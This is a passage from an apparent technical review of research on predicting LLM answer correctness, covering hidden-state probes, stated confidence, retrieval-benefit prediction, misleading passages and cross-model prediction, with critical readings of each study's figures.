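On TriviaQA, the embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a vector computed from the question outside the model was enough to predict correctness, and using hidden states gave no advantage. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it is a logistic regression, which can use its training data better than the probe's difference of averages can. On other factual questions, the probe kept much more of its accuracy and beat the classifier. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information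 about the answering model that the meaning of the question doesn't.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe beat both baselines on everything except TriviaQA and GSM8K, but their results include two other exceptions. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the embedding classifier beat it on Olympic medals. Stated confidence was also a weak baseline. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was close to 0.5 for two of the models, far below the 0.94 or higher that Meyer and colleagues found for newer models.

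The failure on GSM8K leads them to suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness separately. But a probe they trained on trivia predicted with an AUROC of 0.83 whether answers to questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" were correct, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The difficulty may instead be that GSM8K problems take several steps, and the model hasn't yet made its mistake when it reaches the end of the question. The models were right on only 11 to 44 percent of these problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out the steps.

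Probes also transferred best between similar questions in other tests. Kale's predictors worked on new datasets of the same type but much less well when he moved them from factual questions to mathematics. Mahaut and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset to recognise true statements, then tested it on statements made from PopQA. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by between 0.15 and 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81, where chance is 0.5.

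When a probe is applied to data unlike its training data, its ranking of answers often worsens less than its probabilities do. Kyriakou and colleagues applied their French probe for Qwen3 8B to Spanish search questions, and the AUROC stayed at 0.82 while the ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. But the AUROC fell to 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English, 0.08 to 0.09 lower than for probes trained in those languages. On competition mathematics, Xi and colleagues found that their factual probe could still rank answers but its probabilities were wrong.

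In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and the researchers labelled these replies as wrong. The probe gave them the lowest scores, below ordinary mistakes, which the researchers see as a sign that it measures confidence. But the researchers included these replies among the wrong answers when training the probe, so it may have learned in part to detect them, and part of its AUROC may come from predicting abstention.

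### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues had ten responses to each question, so they could test whether the probe distinguishes correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. It was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the ordinary AUROC on every dataset, and the probe did no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

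They also used the probe to choose an answer, keeping the response with the highest score for each question. At every layer, this had nearly the same accuracy as a majority vote, which keeps the most common answer, and the result held when they sampled 32 responses per question. Both accuracies were far below the share of questions with at least one right response, so the model often produced a right answer that the probe did not score highest.

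An AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions is compatible with this, because a score can rank answers well by question difficulty alone, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. If a model has learned a lot about some entities and almost nothing about others, it will get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A score that distinguishes these two kinds of question will separate most right answers from wrong ones.

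The scores for individual questions fit this explanation. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave the highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest to those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. A person's fame is a good predictor of whether a model knows their birth year, but it can't be used to check whether a particular year is correct.

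### Comparing probes with word counts

If a probe mostly detects the type of question, a much simpler classifier might do the same from the question's words alone. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares the two on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The simpler classifier uses word counts, gives rare words more weight, and ignores word order.

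Their probes predicted agreement among sampled answers, not correctness. For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much the meanings differed. They labelled the question "inconsistent" if the difference was above the median for that model and dataset. The probe predicted this label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

They trained probes at 21 depths and looked for the first two consecutive depths where the AUROC was at least 0.65. The first of these was, on average, 7 percent of the way through the model for factual datasets and 28 percent for mathematical ones. The factual result does not show that a model's early layers encode whether it can recall a fact, because in 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, the probe at that early layer did no better than the word-count classifier. Across all 11,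 the early probes had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the word-count classifiers.

PopQA may suit a word-count classifier especially well because many of its questions follow the same patterns, such as asking for a person's occupation. If a model answers questions of one pattern consistently and those of another erratically, the classifier can learn this from one or two words in the question.

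Probes on deeper layers did better. At the best layer, the average AUROC was 0.88, and the probe beat the word counts in all 11 combinations. That record proves little, because Ghosh and colleagues kept only combinations in which a probe at some depth had beaten the word counts. They also picked the best of 21 depths on about 100 questions, which makes the average somewhat too high. The probe's 0.07 advantage over the word counts probably reflects some real information beyond the wording, but its true size is uncertain.

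### One comparison of three signals

Ghosh and colleagues also compared how well stated confidence, the probe and sampling agreement predicted correctness on the same 842 questions. They first rescaled each signal on held-out questions. The table splits the Brier score into the reliability penalty and the credit for resolution.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
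| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The models were right on 28 percent of the questions, so a perfect predictor would have a resolution of 0.202. Stated confidence achieves 16 percent of that, the probe 25 percent and agreement 31 percent. This order makes sense, since Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict agreement from a single reading of the question, while measuring agreement requires ten answers.

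Even these low figures may be too high. The 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and dataset with different accuracies, and Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the signals separately in each one. A signal that returned only the average accuracy of its combination would have some resolution. After the rescaling, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. These differences probably also account for some of the 0.032 for stated confidence.

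How far a probe outperforms stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask the model for its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues used three prompts. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The rank correlation was 0.126 between the number and the phrases, 0.247 between the phrases and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between the number and the decision to answer.

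Part of the reason is that the models' stated confidence hardly varied. Of 15,000 responses, 87 percent were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly the numbers can correlate with anything else. The models' decisions were also inconsistent with these numbers. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is at least 90 percent sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 27 percent of the questions where they stated 90 or more. Almost any probe will beat stated confidence in a study that uses the numerical prompt with small models like these.

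### Controlling for difficulty in a looped model

Kirin tried to separate the difficulty of a question from the progress of an answer. He used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. A probe can read each layer on each pass. The questions were artificial logic problems with a few facts and rules, in which the model had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

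To avoid the problem of answers stated early, one test used only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and excluded responses that had already given an answer by then. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability over the same tokens. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so these figures are rough.

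Two simple facts about each question explained a good part of the difference. The length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof had an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves. Kirin then fixed his analysis in advance and repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, with six such facts in the baseline. The results were:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.530 |
| Token probability and six facts about the question | 0.681 |
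| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

The hidden states predicted no better than the baseline. Adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts used in the baseline was which option is correct. Nobody would know that for a new question, so the baseline would be somewhat weaker in practice.

Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs (interval 64 to 83 percent). That is better than the 0.65 that Xi and colleagues found, even though this probe saw only the start of the reasoning. The probe seems to detect how quickly the model reaches a conclusion. The wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78 percent of all the pairs Kirin collected. The probe ranked 76 percent of those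 pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the rest.

A word-count classifier on the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75 percent of the 73 pairs, so the signs of a hasty answer are visible in the text, and the hidden states weren't needed to find them. The probe's result may also be specific to this model and task. The probe preferred the right answer in 53 percent of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57 percent of 102 pairs on an earlier version of the model, and both intervals include 50 percent.

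### Unstated knowledge or easy questions

Xi and colleagues summarise a disagreement among researchers about how to interpret probes. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue that models contain more factual knowledge than their answers express. Servedio and colleagues (2025) found that internal states only weakly indicate which of a model's own responses is correct.

Experiments on open models support one version of the claim that a model knows more than it says, namely that its hidden states contain information, missing from its stated confidence, about whether it will be right. Kale's probes outperformed stated confidence when both came from the same prompt, and the probe of Xi and colleagues stayed fairly well calibrated on datasets where rescaled stated confidence did not.

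That information seems to be mainly about the question. It is still useful, because the same question can vary in difficulty between models, and probes transferred to new factual datasets better than question embeddings did. But on familiar questions an outside classifier can often match the probe. A study that reports a high AUROC for a probe without testing word counts, a question embedding or simple measures of difficulty as baselines hasn't shown that the information had to come from inside the model.

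The claim can also mean that the hidden states favour the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The evidence for this reading is much weaker. If it were generally true, a probe should pick the right answer from a model's own responses more often than a majority vote does, but it couldn't in the tests by Xi and colleagues.

A probe trained differently might do better. Xi and colleagues trained theirs on answers to many different questions, so it could do well in training mostly by learning to recognise easy questions. Kirin trained a probe on pairs of answers to the same question, so it had to learn how the answers differed. On groups of finished answers from public datasets, it picked one of the best in up to 64 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent by chance. But many of the wrong answers in mathematics and coding were deliberately damaged copies of right ones, which may be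 easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. On answers the model had written itself, selecting by features such as length and token probability worked about as well as using the probe.

Neither use of a probe helps much when a model has learned something false. Xi and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions on which Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe's average score for these answers was 0.67. The model recalls such an error as consistently as a fact, and a probe that uses only the model's activations can't check the answer against another source.

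## Retrieved passages as evidence about an answer

A retrieved passage comes from outside the model, so it can expose errors that confidence and probes miss. But a passage can be wrong, and a model that reads a wrong passage often repeats the error with high confidence. The larger experiments with passages mostly study whether reading them improves the model's answer. Confidence and retrieval scores both predict this benefit moderately well, often with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.75. There is much less evidence that passages help predict whether an answer is correct.

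### Similarity, sufficiency and support

Suppose a system searches a collection before answering the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. The passages it finds have three properties that are easy to confuse.

A retrieval score measures how similar a passage is to the question. A retriever can compare their vectors, or it can count the words they share and give rare words more weight. A slower model called a reranker reads the question and passage together and outputs a relevance score.

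Retrieved passages are sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) defines a context as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A language model can judge sufficiency. *Knowing When to Stop* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model the question and the context, with instructions to answer "YES" if the context is enough and "NO" if it isn't.

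A context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. A page that wrongly named Kazuo Tanaka as the 2010 winner would be sufficient. *Sufficient Context* also counts a text as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, although a model could easily pick the wrong Mia.

Support means that the passages back up the specific answer the model gave. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) splits a model's output into separate claims and calls a claim faithful if the passages entail it. A faithful claim can still be false. An answer can also be correct but unsupported, for example if the model recalls Sugeno from memory and the passages don't mention 2010.

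| Quantity | How to compute it | Can it differ between two answers to one question? | How it can be high when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | vectors, shared words or a reranker | no | the passage is on the right subject but lacks the fact |
| Sufficiency | a model judges the question and passages | no | the model misreads the passage, or the passage is wrong |
| Support | a model judges the answer against the passages | yes | the passage is wrong and the model repeats it |

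With the same passages, only support could favour Sugeno over Tanaka.

A passage can also help a model without containing the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) estimates how useful each passage is to the answering model and uses the estimates to predict whether the model's answer is correct. In one example, the model answered correctly using a passage that didn't explicitly mention the answer. In another, the estimated usefulness was high, but Gemma2-9B named the wrong magazine.

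### Which answers a passage changes

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answer questions with no passages (closed-book), with one passage and with five. They tested seven combinations of dataset, model and passage source, with about 2,000 questions in each. In three settings, the retriever ranked a small pool of passages that came with each question and usually contained the answer. In the other four, it searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

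The rates they report give the following breakdown for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with five passages.

| Outcome | Pool | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without passages | 50.4% | 40.9% |
| Rescued: wrong without passages, right with them | 33.7% | 14.7% |
| Harmed: right without passages, wrong with them | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| Wrong with and without passages | 12.2% | 31.2% |

The model's closed-book accuracy was 54 percent. Pool passages raised it to 84 percent, but Wikipedia passages raised it to only 56 percent because they made almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. For Qwen3-32B, five Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy from 68 to 62 percent.

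Dong and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. They tested how well low confidence separates rescued answers from harmed ones, excluding questions where the passages made no difference. They ran this test for the steps from no passages to one and from one to five, and repeated it with the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. The table gives the AUROCs.

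| Setting | First passage: confidence | First passage: retriever scores | One to five: confidence | One to five: retriever scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
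| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In every setting, confidence predicts whether the first passage will rescue or harm an answer, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.74. For the next four passages, its predictions are close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.58.

The definitions explain much of this difference. A rescued answer was wrong before the model read the passage, and a harmed answer was right. So for the first passage, the test measures whether confidence separates wrong closed-book answers from right ones among the questions where the passage changed the outcome. Confidence can do this without any information about the passage. In the step from one passage to five, the answer that may change is the one the model gave after reading one passage, but closed-book confidence applies to its earlier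 answer. Confidence in the one-passage answer would be a more natural signal, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it.

Retriever scores are predictive for the additional passages only in the Natural Questions and MS MARCO pools, at 0.69 and 0.61. The MS MARCO result is less reliable because a manual check found errors in 12.5 percent of the labels sampled. The scores do better on the first passage, where they beat confidence in three settings and come within 0.01 of it in two more. Similarity to a collection predicted correctness poorly in the studies by Nguyen and by Kumaran and colleagues, but it can still predict whether a passage will help.

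Dong and colleagues point out that retriever scores exist only after a search, so they can't inform a decision to skip it. But a system could search first and then use the scores to decide whether to show the passage to the model, though Dong and colleagues didn't test this. In their timings, retrieving one passage took 18 milliseconds, while Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds on average to answer a TriviaQA question closed-book. A system that searched first would need to generate only one answer per question, while one that relied on closed-book confidence would often need two.

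### How much accuracy the ranking adds

A retrieval policy should beat one that gives the same number of passages to random questions. Let *S* be the set of questions for which the policy retrieves, and let *D* be 1 for a rescued answer, −1 for a harmed one and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues show that the policy's advantage over random choice is

$$\text{Acc(policy)}-\text{Acc(random)}=\text{Cov}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[q\in S],\,D(q)\bigr)$$

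The policy therefore gains only if the questions it selects benefit more from retrieval than the average question. In the TriviaQA pool, one passage raised accuracy by 24 points on average. When retrieval was limited to half of the questions, choosing the least confident half gave an accuracy 7.5 points higher than choosing at random. By the formula, a passage raised accuracy by about 39 points in the selected half and 9 points in the other.

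With a budget of half a passage per question, the confidence policy beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With larger budgets, its advantage mostly disappeared in the pools. This is because a policy with no budget limit can beat the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve" by at most the smaller of the rescue and harm rates. A perfect policy, which is right whenever either option would be, improves on always retrieving only by the answers that retrieval harms, and on never retrieving only by the answers it rescues. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this limit is 3.7 points with five pool passages and 13.2 with five Wikipedia passages. With a budget of two Wikipedia passages per question, the confidence policy gained 5.1 points.

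Some of these gains disappear when the time needed to generate the closed-book answer is counted. At equal latency, confidence kept its advantage in only three settings, all with Wikipedia passages. Even there, the gain for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions depended on the grading rule. With a budget of two passages and latency ignored, the gain was 3.5 points under the lenient rule but 0.6 points under exact match, because the model gave longer answers after reading passages.

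For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a logistic correction lowered the ECE from 0.334 to 0.061 in predicting whether the closed-book answer was correct. It did not change which questions the policy retrieved passages for, because it kept the answers ranked in the same order.

The corrected scores also show that predicting benefit differs from predicting correctness. On TriviaQA, their Brier score was 0.182, compared with 0.248 for a constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy. On MS MARCO, confidence barely improved on the constant (0.122 compared with 0.125), but it still separated rescued answers from harmed ones with an AUROC of 0.63.

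### Stated confidence and benefit from retrieval

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested whether stated confidence can guide retrieval in three newer models, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. The researchers also ran every question once without retrieval and once with it.

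| Model name reported by the gateway | Mean stated confidence | Exact-match rate | ECE | AUROC for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.849 | 0.364 | 0.487 | 0.633 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.528 | 0.606 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.655 | 0.232 | 0.426 | 0.588 |

All three models look severely overconfident, but exact match probably exaggerates the problem. Meyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered 88 percent of 99 TriviaQA questions correctly under exact match. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the model listed as Claude Sonnet 5 had a word-overlap score of only 0.606 on TriviaQA without retrieval, and exact match can't be higher than word overlap. Longer answers may explain part of this difference. Sah and colleagues reached the models through a third-party gateway and caution that the gateway's model names don't confirm which versions it served.

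The last column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a question benefits from retrieval, not whether the answer is correct. Over all three models, it is 0.628. A question counts as benefiting if retrieval raised the answer's word-overlap score by any amount, which happened in 35 percent of cases. Some of these increases may come only from changes in wording. If a passage led a model to write "Michio Sugeno" instead of "The winner was Michio Sugeno", the score would rise although both answers are correct.

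This AUROC isn't comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, who left out questions where retrieval made no difference. Sah and colleagues kept them, so if a model has low confidence on a question that it gets wrong with or without passages, that question counts against confidence in this study.

Sah and colleagues also report correlations of 0.28 to 0.31 between stated confidence and the word-overlap score of the final answer. The model stated its confidence in a provisional answer, but for most questions it wrote the final answer after retrieval, so these correlations don't measure how well stated confidence predicts the quality of the provisional answer.

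Using confidence to decide when to retrieve gave an average word-overlap score of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. This method used 20 percent fewer passages than always retrieving but 28 percent more tokens, because the system had to generate a provisional answer for every question.

I doubt that the confidence scores caused the improvement over always retrieving. With gpt-5.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the confidence policy retrieved for every question, so it was the same as always retrieving. It still scored 0.666, compared with 0.651 for always retrieving. That difference of 0.015 must come from random variation or some other difference between the runs, and it is about as large as the overall improvement of 0.016.

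Their threshold analysis avoids this problem because it combines answers from the two fixed policies without running the models again. For Gemini, retrieving only for the 63 percent of questions with confidence below 1 gave a score of 0.500, about the same as always retrieving. Retrieving for the same share of randomly chosen questions should give about 0.48, judging by Gemini's average scores under the two policies. In this case, using stated confidence seems to have reduced searches without lowering answer quality.

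### What a passage does to confidence

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how much a passage's correctness affects the answer. They gave six open models TriviaQA questions with no document, a correct document, an unrelated document, or an edited document in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Averaged across models, accuracy was 61 percent with no document, 86 percent with a correct one, 51 percent with an unrelated one and 34 percent with an edited one.

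Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, examined how the probabilities behind such answers change. They tested Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question 15 times each with no passage, a correct passage and a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible errors.

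Their confidence measure uses the *K* highest logits for a token, written here as $a_1$ to $a_K$:

$$\text{uncertainty}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Higher logits therefore mean lower uncertainty. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about who is president of the United States. Without a passage, the four highest logits shown are 30.62, 25.87, 25.75 and 20.35, and the uncertainty is 0.038. When the model is given a false statement that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the four highest are 45.28, 32.04, 30.40 and 28.60, and the uncertainty falls to 0.029. The probability of the first token, calculated over only the four tokens shown, also rises from about 0.98 to almost 1.

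Over the full set of questions, correct passages made answers more accurate and lowered the uncertainty of answers that changed from mostly wrong to mostly right. When a misleading passage changed a model's answers from mostly right to mostly wrong, the uncertainty stayed low or fell further when it should have risen. Gemma3-12B had the most confident errors.

This is good evidence that models can be confident when a passage misleads them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues analysed only questions where the passage had changed the answers from mostly right to mostly wrong, which excludes cases where the false passage didn't mislead the model. The plotted uncertainty is also an average over the most confident tokens in each answer. These tokens may only complete a name the model has already begun, and the token that introduces the false fact could be less certain.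 Adding the same positive number to every logit also lowers the uncertainty without changing the token probabilities, so the measure isn't equivalent to token probability.

### Detecting a misleading passage

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence or its activations can show which of two documents is correct. For each question, they computed both scores with each document and counted how often each score was higher with the correct one. The activation score is how closely the answer's hidden states match the parts of the document that the model attended to most, minus an estimate of how much the model relied on its stored knowledge. The table gives averages over four models.

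| Score | Higher with the correct document than the edited one | Higher with the correct document than an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before answering | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Stated confidence after answering | 19.9% | 65.9% |
| Internal score | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| Probability of the right answer | 84.8% | 76.6% |

Stated confidence often fell when the document was unrelated, but it was rarely higher with a correct document than with an edited one. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model can remain confident when given a misleading passage.

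The figures of about 20 percent look further below chance than they are. Liu and colleagues compare them with a random baseline of 50 percent, but they count only cases where the score was strictly higher with the correct document. Models often state the same round number twice, and every tie counts as a failure. If 60 percent of the pairs were ties and the rest split evenly, uninformative confidence scores would produce a result of 20 percent.

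The internal score rarely produces ties, so its 79.2 percent is easier to interpret. It shows that activations differ depending on whether a document is correct, possibly because the correct document agrees with what the model has learned. If so, the score might not work for facts the model hasn't learned. The test also requires two versions of a document for the same question, and a working system usually can't identify which of its documents has a correct counterpart.

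The last row of the table is useful for analysis but can't be used as a predictor, because computing the probability of the right answer requires the answer key. A high result is also unsurprising, because the correct document contains the right answer and the edited document had every mention of it replaced.

Both studies also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict correctness from hidden states. Liu and colleagues did this for answers given without documents, and Zhou and colleagues seem to have done the same. On TriviaQA, Zhou and colleagues' best probes had AUROCs of 0.783 to 0.818, only slightly higher than token probability's 0.774 to 0.806. These results don't show whether a probe can recognise an answer copied from a false passage.

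The model's confidence before retrieval may be a better warning sign. In Dong and colleagues' results for the first passage, when a passage changed whether an answer was correct, the change was more likely to be from right to wrong if closed-book confidence was high. A system could therefore flag cases where a passage changes an answer that had high confidence. This wouldn't help if the model had no answer of its own, or if the passage repeated an error the model had already learned.

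### Whether a retrieval term improves a combined score

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, combined confidence with information about the passages in a single score for whether an answer is correct. The system retrieves five passages, answers the question and computes the score. If the score is below a threshold, it retrieves more passages and tries again, for up to three rounds. The score is

$$\text{Conf}=0.7\,S_1+0.05\,S_2+0.25\,S_3$$

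$S_1$ is the model's certainty, measured by average token probability for Qwen and by agreement among three samples for Llama and Claude. $S_2$ is the cosine similarity between the answer and the passages, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and is meant to measure support. $S_3$ is the variance of the reranker's scores after they are rescaled to the same range. Kamthan argues that widely spread scores mean the reranker has separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

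The table gives AUROCs for correctness under exact match, with 200 questions in each row.

| Model and dataset | Combined score | Model certainty | Answer–passage similarity | Variance of reranker scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 |
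| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 |

The combined score is lower than model certainty alone in every row. The gap is negligible for Qwen and Llama but larger for Claude. The two columns may not cover exactly the same answers, since the combined score may come from answers generated after extra retrieval. Even so, there is no evidence here that the passage terms improve the prediction. Kamthan tested each signal separately but didn't remove terms one at a time from the combined score, which would have shown whether the retrieval term adds anything.

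The first version of the variance term had the wrong sign. On HotpotQA with Claude, subtracting the variance gave an AUROC of 0.427, and adding it gave 0.573. Choosing the sign after seeing the results guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5 on that data. For Qwen, adding the variance gave 0.429, so subtracting it would have worked better.

The stated weights also can't have produced all of the published results. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so the combined score can't exceed 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.81. With a threshold of 0.9, the system should always have used all three rounds, but Kamthan reports averages of 1.27 rounds for Qwen and 2.61 for Claude on HotpotQA.

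If the system did use these weights, the passage terms would have had almost no effect for Llama and Claude. Agreement among three samples can only be one-third, two-thirds or 1, and each step changes the score by 0.23. The two passage terms together can change the score by at most 0.11, so they could only break ties between answers with equal agreement.

In Kamthan's main result, for Claude on TriviaQA, 57.6 percent of the 139 answers scoring above 0.6 were correct, and none of the 61 scoring below it were. With the stated weights, an answer would pass this threshold if and only if all three samples agreed, whatever the passage terms were. Exact-match grading may also make the separation look cleaner than it is. It rejected "Wichita, Kansas" when the answer key listed "Wichita". If Claude's wording varied between samples, that could have both lowered the measured agreement and made exact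 match more likely to reject the answer.

The similarity between an answer and the retrieved passages is a poor measure of support. For Claude, it ranks answers worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.353 and 0.374. Kamthan attributes this to the difference in length between a two-word answer and a long passage, which could explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not one so far below it. Grading may again contribute, because a longer answer probably resembles the passages more and is also more likely to fail exact match.

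Kamthan suggests replacing this signal with a test of whether the passages entail the answer. This test would measure support directly and could distinguish Sugeno from Tanaka when a passage names the winner, but it would still accept a wrong answer copied from a false passage. To find out whether the entailment score improves on confidence, researchers would have to predict the correctness of the same answers with and without it, and include passages that contain errors.

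## Predicting one model's correctness with another model

A second language model can also help check an answer, because it has learned different facts and makes different mistakes. In recent tests, models usually predicted the correctness of their own answers no better than other models of similar ability did. On factual questions, however, probes on a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness slightly better than probes on another model's hidden states did.

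### The logic of the swap test

If Llama has private information about its own reliability, it should be better than an equally able model, such as Qwen, at predicting whether Llama's answer to the Rosenblatt question is correct. The swap test checks this by having each model predict whether its own answers and the other model's answers are correct.

Both directions are necessary. Qwen might beat Llama at predicting Llama's success just because Qwen is a better predictor in general, and one model's mistakes might be easier for anyone to predict. Averaging over both directions removes these differences, at least if they add up simply:

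$$\text{self-advantage}=\frac{A_{L\to L}+A_{Q\to Q}}{2}-\frac{A_{L\to Q}+A_{Q\to L}}{2}$$

Here $A_{L\to Q}$ is the AUROC when Llama predicts Qwen's correctness. Private information should make the self-advantage positive.

Whether the predictor sees the answer also matters, because seeing it favours a different model over the one that wrote it. If Llama wrote "Tanaka" and Qwen has stored the fact that Sugeno won, Qwen can reject the answer without any information about Llama. Llama would probably accept "Tanaka", because it would check the answer against the same faulty memory that produced it. If Qwen doesn't see the answer, it can only estimate whether Llama is likely to answer correctly.

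### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models wrote free-form responses to MMLU questions, and a grading model with the answer key marked them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 of these graded responses to predict whether a response was correct, answering "yes" or "no". In a second version, the predictor saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer it. The score is the probability of "yes". The test used about 3,500 new questions.

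| Predictor and target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Qwen predicts Llama's success with a slightly higher AUROC than Llama does, which is evidence that Llama has no advantage in predicting itself. Xiao and colleagues highlight the accuracies of 77.6 and 78.2 percent to support the same conclusion, but these are weaker evidence. Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do just as well.

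By the formula above, the self-advantage is 0.013 with only the question and −0.017 with the response. For a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the values are 0.009 and −0.014. The paper gives no uncertainty for these AUROCs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's clear lead on Llama's responses to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5 percent of MMLU correctly. That is probably part of the reason, but Qwen also ranks Llama's responses better than its own (0.875 against 0.838), while Llama ranks the two sets about equally well. One would expect this if models have trouble recognising their own mistakes.

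Fine-tuning could have hidden some of the private information a model has about its own correctness, so the researchers also tested five models without fine-tuning, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model predicted whether its own answers and those of the other four were correct. The average AUROC was 0.685 for the five self-predictions and 0.694 for the 20 cross-predictions. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, and Mistral-7B was the worst, even for its own answers.

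### Whether differences in confidence match differences in ability

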